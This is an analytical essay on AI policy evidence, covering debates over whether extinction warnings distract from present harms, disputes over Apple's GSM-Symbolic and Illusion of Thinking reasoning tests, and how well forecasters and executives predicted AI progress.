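Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. By "normal" they mean like electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Invention can be fast while working practices change slowly. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings around them, and hospitals are slow to trust a tool whose mistakes could kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect governments to have time to adapt. They favour measures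 such as reporting accidents and strengthening defences, and they oppose attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands, which they think would concentrate power and make failures worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing for jobs than for attacks. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network doesn't have to reorganise a workforce or satisfy a regulator before using a new model. They reply that defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. That requires hospitals to act quickly, but their own theory that organisations adopt new technology slowly suggests that hospitals won't.

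Bender and LeCun could share a low opinion of language models and still disagree about how to regulate them, because some harms come from weak systems and others from strong ones. If police compare a photograph with pictures of 100,000 innocent people, a system that wrongly matches one in 1,000 produces 100 false suspects, while one ten times more accurate produces 10. A critic worried about wrongful arrests therefore has more reason to regulate the less accurate system, though for programs that write attack code, the more capable system is the greater concern.

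A high opinion of AI's abilities doesn't determine a person's policy views either. Andreessen fits none of the four positions, since he expects AI to be enormously powerful and wants governments not to restrict it. A legislator who hears that a witness is "skeptical about AI" still has to ask which harm the witness has in mind.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Bender and Hanna wrote in Scientific American that the real threat from AI is wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, not its imagined power to wipe out humanity. Many critics go further and say that fear of extinction draws attention away from such harms.

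Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second that May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with another 4,800 Americans. Some participants saw five headlines with short opening texts, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news items in the style of The New York Times. The five were all about existential risks, all about immediate harms or all about benefits. A control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later studies also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

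In all groups of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose in the first study, by 0.18 points, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

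One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Based on its figures, any true fall was probably smaller than about 0.2 points.

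The title of their article is therefore a little too strong. In the text, they claim only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. They also acknowledge that their original question about capability may have mixed up how likely a harm was with how serious it would be, so they later asked about each separately. The experiments tested the effect of reading five headlines once, while the critics are worried about years of news coverage.

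The critics also worry about the effect on institutions. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to build it, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The image could have these effects without changing readers' opinions of present risks such as deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also separates institutional effects from effects on readers' opinions, and treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

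*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the investment. ChatGPT's success could have attracted the money, and the rush to build more powerful systems could then have caused the fear. Critics who say extinction warnings distracted officials from present harms would need evidence that officials dropped or delayed work on those harms because of the warnings. Europe's AI Act is a poor example for them, because Oldenburg and Papyshev describe it as shaped by critics concerned with present harms, and the European Union adopted it in 2024, after the warnings. The Future of Life Institute also co-wrote a letter in October 2023 asking for American laws against both present harms and emerging threats.

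Extinction warnings may not hold the public's attention well in any case. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wanted to find messages that would get people involved, so they were not neutral about the value of public concern. But Hoes and Gilardi's participants also worried most about immediate harms.

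### What the opponents disagree about

Koçak and colleagues wanted to know whether people who disagree about AI differ over facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. They analysed nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with researchers, executives and other public figures. Two language models independently summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the summaries down into conclusions and the premises supporting them. A third model compared the results and made the final decision. The models then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for incompatible premises.

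On existential risk they examined 9,182 pairs of arguments and found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. They then separated the basic disagreements from those that would disappear if a more basic one were resolved:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Current or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
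| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |

Optimists and pessimists thus disagreed mostly about what AI will do and how it will come about. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether people could recover from a serious failure by using good AI systems against bad ones, and whether past countermeasures to new technologies are any guide when there may be no second chance. They can answer these questions without deciding whether a language model really reasons. In an earlier project, opposing experts spent months discussing AI risk. The project also traced their disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes, and few of them changed their minds.

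The method probably makes disputes about facts look rarer than they are. Koçak and colleagues assumed that each type of premise would cause disagreement in proportion to how often people used it. But many facts in an interview are background that nobody would dispute, so facts would make up a smaller share of the disagreements even if people argued fiercely about the few that mattered.

The pairing also combines interviews from different years. The example about jobs sets Sam Altman's views from 2023 against those of the investor Ray Dalio from 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. Some of the disagreements about the future may exist only because one guest was interviewed later and knew more. One host also chose all the guests, and the models had to guess at unstated premises in 76% of the conclusions.

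Two doctoral students checked the models' work and accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation. But they compared the arguments with the models' own summaries, so they could not have noticed anything the summaries left out. They also reused the 30 summaries from an earlier round, in which they had found more faults, and they did not check the comparison between opponents that produced the main result.

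A factual claim also counts as disputed only if the other guest addresses the same subject. LeCun said in his interview that a language model gives no meaningful help in making biological weapons beyond what a search engine or library offers. Yampolskiy argued about controlling superintelligence and did not address this claim, so the comparison shows no disagreement about it. Other experts do dispute it, and a government can have it tested.

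## Tests of reasoning: GSM-Symbolic and The Illusion of Thinking

A government can test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work by comparing those who use it with those who don't. Testing whether a model reasons is harder, because testers first have to agree on what would count as failing. Researchers at Apple made the two best-known attempts, in 2024 and 2025, and both times concluded that language models fall short of real reasoning. Critics found faults in both tests, and in 2026 newer systems did things the Apple studies had suggested were out of reach.

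### School problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only basic arithmetic. By 2024 the best models got about 95% of them right. But the problems had been online since 2021, so the answers might have been in the models' training data.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates that keep the solution steps but leave the names and numbers blank. They filled in each template in 50 ways and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. A pupil who understands the original problem should do about as well when the names and numbers change.

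GSM-Symbolic also lengthened the questions by adding clauses. Some affected the answer, such as a further discount on a phone call, while others were irrelevant. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

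The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two further clauses that matter | An irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-9b-it (Google) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
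| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

Changing only the names in the problems lowered the models' accuracy less than changing the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". They based this claim about process on evidence about transfer, meaning how well the models solved altered problems.

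Mirzadeh and colleagues' own results fit the claim poorly for the strongest models. Changing the names and numbers in the problems lowered GPT-4o's score by a tenth of a point, and adding two clauses slightly raised o1-preview's. They acknowledged that o1-preview was robust to the added clauses, but thought it shared the smaller models' limitations because irrelevant clauses still misled it.

### Which drops survived

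A score on 100 questions is imprecise. If a model has an 85% chance of answering each question correctly, its score will vary with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, so anything from 78 to 92 would be unremarkable, and a fall from 85 to 81 may be due to chance.

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov made this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts. They found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the questions with new names and numbers, and one did significantly better. They also found the variation in scores among the 50 sets of questions unsurprising, though the Apple researchers had thought it striking. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst sets were about 15 points apart. For a model that averages 82%, chance alone would produce a gap of about 17 points if every answer were independent.

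Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that chance should play no part. They argued that someone who understands a question will answer it correctly whatever the person in it is called, and showed that Gemma2-9b did not do this even when only the names changed. They also conceded that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. Their standard reasonably describes a perfect reasoner, but they gave no measurements of how close people come to it.

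In 2026 Dominika Długosz and two colleagues repeated the main GSM-Symbolic experiment for *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They used 20 of the 25 models, leaving out OpenAI's four and one of Microsoft's. Their analysis accounted for some problems being harder than others, so it did not treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent pieces of evidence. Tested individually, eight models did significantly worse on the new versions. But testing 20 models at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one false positive. After correcting for this, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

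The largest drop in Apple's results disappeared when Długosz and colleagues retested the model. Apple's table shows Google's Gemma-7b falling from 50% to 25.6%, but it also gives 25.6% for a second version of the model, which Google had trained to follow instructions. Długosz and colleagues measured 47.7% for the first version, almost the same as its 48% on the original questions, and 22.8% for the second. Someone at Apple probably entered one model's score for both.

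The new questions also contained larger numbers. In one original problem a child has 14 bouncy balls, while in Apple's template the number ranges from 85 to 200. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers, four of the eight drops were no longer significant. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program for each problem and the computer did the arithmetic. It then scored 63% on the original questions and 67% on the new ones, so it had apparently understood the problems but miscalculated. Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which the researchers could find no explanation except patterns learned in training.

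Changing the questions did make a difference. In the re-evaluation, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, typically by about six points, and eight of the drops were statistically significant, far more than chance would produce. Training on leaked questions could explain some of the decline, and larger numbers in the new versions could explain some of the rest. These modest drops no longer support the conclusion that the models have a general inability to reason. The evidence is also limited to small models, since none of the 20 had more than 27 billion parameters.

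### The small kiwis

Chance cannot explain the drops in accuracy caused by irrelevant clauses. Ivanova and colleagues found them statistically significant for all 25 models, and GPT-4o lost about 32 points. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine this part of the study.

The dispute here is over whether the clauses were irrelevant. People usually mention a fact because it matters, so a model might reasonably suppose that the questioner wanted the small kiwis left out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this. Apple had not released its questions containing irrelevant clauses, so Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged whether each could affect the answer. GPT-5.5 accepted only 117 as irrelevant. In one rejected clause, officials later reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which plausibly changes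 his total.

With all 945 clauses, the drop was about as large as in Apple's study. With only the 117, neither GPT-4o nor two newer Claude models lost more than two points, a drop that could be due to chance. Progress in AI can't explain the difference, because the version of GPT-4o tested was the one available when the Apple study came out.

This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, but a language model classified which clauses were ambiguous, and it may have rejected the very clauses that tend to confuse language models. A second model, used as a check, passed 36% of them and the result held, but that model could have had the same bias, so human judges would have been better.

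Some of the model answers in Apple's published examples are also plainly wrong. One question asks what a list of school supplies costs now, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The supplies cost $291 at today's prices. Apple's researchers report that o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is wrong on any reading of the question.

### Four puzzles

Puzzles avoid most of these difficulties because a program can check every move and researchers can make a puzzle bigger without changing its rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles. Four of the six researchers behind it had also worked on *GSM-Symbolic*.

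- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row change sides by sliding into a gap or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own is there too.
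- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

The researchers compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and compared the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, with its ordinary version, V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model attempted each size of puzzle 25 times. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, which are short words or parts of words.

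On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less as they neared the size at which they failed, although most were far below the length limit. When the researchers put a full method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

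The most suggestive result in "The Illusion of Thinking" came from comparing two puzzles. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river crossing that takes 11. The researchers thought large river crossings were probably rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. That would fit the idea that the models rely on memory. But the Tower of Hanoi is also repetitive, with a simple rule that gives every move, while a river crossing requires a search.

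### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), within days and credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. He later said he had meant the paper as a joke, but many people took it seriously, and its main objection deserves an answer.

To move a stack of *n* disks, you move the *n* − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. One disk needs one move, and each added disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves and 15 disks need 32,767. Lawsen found that a model uses about 10 tokens to write down a move, so the full answer for 15 disks would take more than 300,000 tokens, about five times the limit, and no model could have passed that test however well it reasoned.

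| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

But the models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek's R1 solved 18% of the puzzles with eight disks and none with nine. A model could write out the eight-disk solution 20 times while thinking and still have room for its answer. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a repeat of the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of only 30,000 tokens, in which no answer was cut short. The objection is therefore valid for the results with 13 disks or more, which Shojaee and colleagues removed from their revised version, but it does not explain the collapse that began at seven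 or eight.

The first version of the rebuttal seemed to explain that too. It assumed that a model would rewrite its whole list of moves at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the failures began. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. Lawsen corrected the figure to 12 or 13 disks and admitted that the text had given five tokens a move while the formulas used ten.

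He then argued that models stop early by choice, and cited one that had broken off "to avoid making this too long". This could explain the incomplete answers and the decline in the models' output, but not the illegal moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255.

A small, steady rate of mistakes explains more. Suppose a model gets 99.5% of its moves right and a single mistake spoils the answer. It will solve the puzzle 86% of the time with five disks (0.995³¹), 28% of the time with eight and less than 1% of the time with ten. The results look like a sudden collapse because each extra disk doubles the number of chances to make a mistake, even though the model's ability hasn't changed. But a steady rate would put the first mistake at about the same move whatever the size of the puzzle, and Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with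 ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. R1 also still collapsed at eight disks when Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from its choice of words.

Lawsen was right about the river crossings. Six or more pairs of actors and agents can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, so the original study marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases, though they described the problem only as a shift in the "puzzle dynamics". They didn't need the impossible cases, because the models were already failing with three pairs, a solvable puzzle.

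### Programs, and Gary Marcus's replies

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to be sure of the result. He concluded that the models understood the puzzle and that Apple had tested their ability to write out a long list of moves.

Shojaee and colleagues answered that a teacher sets a calculus exam to learn what the pupil understands, even though software can already do the sums. They added that programs for such puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model may just remember one. Both points are fair, but the models also failed when given the method, which suggests that they lacked the ability to carry out a long procedure without a mistake, not the ability to find the procedure.

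Whether that counts as a failure of reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined, and the Apple researchers were not consistent. In *GSM-Symbolic* they said they were testing logical reasoning rather than arithmetic, and chose their numbers accordingly, but in *The Illusion of Thinking* they treated flawless execution of simple steps as part of reasoning.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of neural networks, sided with Apple. He has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols, and both Apple papers cite his book on the subject. In June 2025 he asked in his newsletter whether the puzzle study was a knockout blow for language models, and a few days later he answered seven objections to it. He accepted that the output limit spoiled the results for the largest puzzles, but pointed out that the models had also failed with eight disks,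 where the limit did not matter. When critics said that people also fail at long puzzles, he replied that people build computers to do what people find hard.

Marcus is right on the first point. The second is a good reason to use an ordinary program for such puzzles, but it doesn't show that the models can't reason, since most people would fail by that standard too. He also argued that a model which solves the puzzle by writing a program supports his case for combining neural networks with symbols. That may be true, and it would matter to someone designing an AI system. An official who wants to know what a system can do should let it write programs, because its users will let it do so.

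Apple had fallen behind its rivals in AI, so people had some reason to suspect its motives. But anyone with access to the models could check the result by repeating the eight-disk test.

### Blaming the model or the test

These exchanges are a clear case of the experimenters' regress, in which people judge a test by whether it gives the result they expect. When scores fell, Apple's researchers blamed the models, while their critics blamed the sample, the larger numbers, the ambiguous clauses and the limit on output.

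Several of the disagreements ended within months, when both sides corrected their papers. These were questions that could be settled without defining reasoning, such as how many tokens a solution takes and whether six pairs can cross a river in a boat that holds three (they can't). The two sides still disagree about whether a model that knows the method but makes a mistake at move 40 has failed to reason, and more puzzles won't settle that question.

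Many other tests have the same weakness. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks to see whether they measured what they were supposed to. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, and many of the abilities they were meant to measure had no agreed definition. *GSM-Symbolic* was better than most in both respects because it defined logical reasoning and included a significance test, although the test treated the models' scores on the original 100 questions as exact.

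Researchers can improve construct validity by separating the abilities that a question combines. A school math problem requires a model to read the text, choose the operations and do the arithmetic. Ivanova and colleagues proposed giving models a calculator, and Długosz and colleagues had Phi-2 write programs, which served the same purpose. With a calculator, a model's wrong answers are more likely to come from misreading the problem or choosing the wrong operations.

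### What later systems did

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, released ARC-AGI-3. The test puts an AI system into small, unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%.

Eight months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, below the 79% scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap of almost 30 points between setups shows that a score measures a model together with the software around it. A regulator who tests only the standard setup could badly underestimate what a determined user can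 get the model to do.

Mathematics provided stronger evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it, though Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the proof did not properly credit the human work it rests on. In November the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, was proved using AI.

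No model could have copied these proofs from its training text, because nobody had found them before. Using a program to check a proof line by line also avoids the experimenters' regress, because the result doesn't depend on what anyone believes about machine reasoning. It remains unclear how much people contributed. In a third case that month, three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

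These results refute the strong form of the claim in *GSM-Symbolic*, that language models can only repeat steps they have seen. A skeptic can still say that the new proofs combine familiar steps in new ways, but most human proofs do the same. The results are also strong evidence against the "fundamental barriers" in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The Apple researchers wrote only that models "may" be meeting such barriers, and companies disclose too little about their newest systems for outsiders to tell how much they still rely on the approach Apple tested. But anyone who read the phrase as a forecast was proved wrong within 18 months.

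The claims about reliability remain unsettled. A mathematician can discard a model's failed attempts at a proof, so proving a famous theorem does not show how often the model will make a mistake in a long routine task or be misled by an irrelevant remark in a patient's notes. A perfect score on a set of games does not show this either. Apple's two studies examined failures of this kind and remain a useful guide to what to test.

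How the models reach their answers is also an open question. A correct proof doesn't show how the model found it, or whether the steps it wrote down while working led to the answer. Critics who now say the systems solve hard problems without really reasoning may be right, though their claim is also an example of the AI effect.

There is little evidence that either Apple study influenced a government. Ivanova and colleagues mention that *GSM-Symbolic* received millions of views online, but neither they nor Długosz and colleagues name a law, hearing or official decision that relied on it. The studies may have affected officials indirectly, through news reports and commentators such as Marcus. If so, officials probably heard the claim that AI cannot reason rather than the specific finding that a model from early 2025 tends to go wrong around the fortieth move of a puzzle.

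## Forecasts of AI ability and how far they missed

Tests like Apple's measure only models that already exist. A law takes years to write and bring into force, so legislators also need to know what models will be able to do by then. Several groups have tried to forecast this, and some of their forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They all answered questions from a set of 172, some about the next few years and others about dangers to humanity by 2100.

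Participants worked in four stages, first alone and then in teams, where they could read each other's arguments and revise their forecasts. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made others' forecasts more accurate. It wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

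By September 2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known. Four of them concerned well-known tests of AI. MATH is a set of competition problems for school students, MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The fourth asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened:

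| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who gives an event a 2.3% chance isn't proved wrong when it happens, because about one in 43 such events should happen. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of error. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have put the chance of all four at about one in 32,000. But better language models raised all the scores together, so the results are closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

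Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had already found a similar error. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes his 2021–2023 experiment, in which AI experts and superforecasters predicted scores on MATH and other benchmarks. Actual performance fell in "the far right tail" of the range they had thought possible. By the second year the AI researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

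The AI specialists in the tournament did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions, but this may be partly because they were more optimistic about AI. Climate experts were also more optimistic about their own subject, which made them less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

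Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, and these rules do well on those. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat predicting a continued trend.

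The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would indicate whom to trust about long-term dangers, but it found almost no relationship between how accurate forecasters were and how worried they were about those dangers. A minister therefore cannot choose between a worried expert and a calm one by checking who predicted benchmark results better. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

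### A panel that can change its mind

The tournament recorded people's views only in 2022. Its successor, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys computer scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public every month for three years. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about their speed and size.

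The institute corrected one of its first results after a commentator who writes as titotal found a mistake. The panel had asked people to predict what share of panelists would later judge that a given scenario matched reality, and the institute had presented the answers as the probability of the scenario. But someone who is 70% sure that AI will progress slowly may expect nearly everyone to agree that it did, and answer 95%. An official who read that 95% as a probability would have thought the forecaster far more certain than she was.

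The panel's main advantage is that it asks the same people the same question more than once. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes its eighth round, in which members revisited a question from summer 2025 for the first time. The panel also covers more than test scores. Its fourth round included questions about company valuations and hiring, as the institute explains in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. Once the forecast deadlines pass, researchers will be able to score the same people's predictions about both AI ability and its economic effects.

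### Radiologists, cars and code

Some well-known people in AI have made the opposite mistake and forecast too much:

| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Result at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, November 2016 | It was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists "within five years" | November 2021 | Hospitals still depended on radiologists |
| Elon Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | Tesla had not made the drive |
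| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure" | End of 2020 | Tesla had none |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | About half at his own company |

Hinton also said that people should stop training radiologists immediately, though he allowed that AI might take ten years rather than five to outperform them. He was thinking about how well a program reads an image, but radiologists also examine patients, carry out procedures and advise other doctors. In 2025 the United States had a shortage of radiologists. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

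Musk had said that regulators would not permit the robotaxis everywhere, but the cars could not yet drive safely without someone ready to take over. Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with a few cars and an employee in the passenger seat of each.

These forecasts are famous largely because they failed, so they can't show how often company heads exaggerate. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a counterexample in the same talk as his own forecast. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) records him saying that in 2019 he and his colleagues had expected models to earn billions of dollars and help people program within five years. If they did expect this, they were right when most people would have doubted them. But he was recalling the prediction after it had succeeded, so his example is as selective as a critic's list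 of failures.

### What "90 percent of the code" means

Amodei's forecast is the easiest of the four to check because Anthropic has since published figures. He hedged the second half, saying that within twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all code. He also said that programmers would still need to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure.

He did not say whose code he meant. When Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the forecast just over seven months later, it counted only Anthropic's code, the interpretation most favorable to him. Redwood, an AI safety research group, put the share at nearer 50% of merged code, which is code that engineers have added to the company's shared codebase. Some teams, but not most, had reached 90%. Counting scripts that are run once and thrown away would have brought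 the total closer to 90%. Redwood based this partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff, so outsiders could not easily check it.

By then Amodei had told an interviewer that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and then, when pressed, that it was true "on many teams". News reports mostly repeated the first answer. This troubled Redwood more than the missed deadline did, because Anthropic wants governments to trust what it tells them about dangerous abilities.

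Redwood guessed that the true figure would reach 90% between 9 and 15 months after the forecast, so by June 2026 at the latest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged as of May 2026. Anthropic considered this a cautious count, because its records miss some of Claude's work and some of the remaining code was generated automatically rather than written by people. Redwood's guess was therefore about right, or slightly too early.

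On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document that American companies must submit before selling shares to the public. The form says that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September. If Anthropic counted roughly as it had before, Amodei's forecast came true at his own company about a year late.

The figure covers less than it seems to. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Anthropic does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also doesn't say how much of the code goes into use without a person changing it. The figure covers only one company, which makes the tool and uses it unusually heavily, so it can't show how much code AI writes in a bank or a hospital.

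The lack of a definition matters even more for the amount of code. Anthropic reported in June that its typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. In October it said the average engineer had contributed more than 45 times as much from July through September. Either output rose more than fivefold in one quarter or the two figures measure different things.

Neither figure measures how much AI raises productivity. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of her week writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI wrote 100% of her code instantly, she could do at most 1.7 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.6). Redwood guessed that if AI wrote 90% of the code, an engineer's productivity would less than double. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much as they would without AI,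 and the company thought the true gain was somewhat lower. It also found that people had become the bottleneck because they could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

All these numbers come from people with something to gain. A high figure for the share of code written by AI makes Claude look valuable to potential investors in Anthropic, just as Musk's robotaxi predictions made Tesla look valuable.

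### Test scores and the economy

Recent forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests and overestimate its effects outside them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people adopt a technology more slowly than companies invent it, which could explain this. Hospitals, insurers and patients would all have to change what they do before a program could replace radiologists. The tournament's climate questions fit the same explanation, since someone has to pay for and build the factories that capture carbon from the air.

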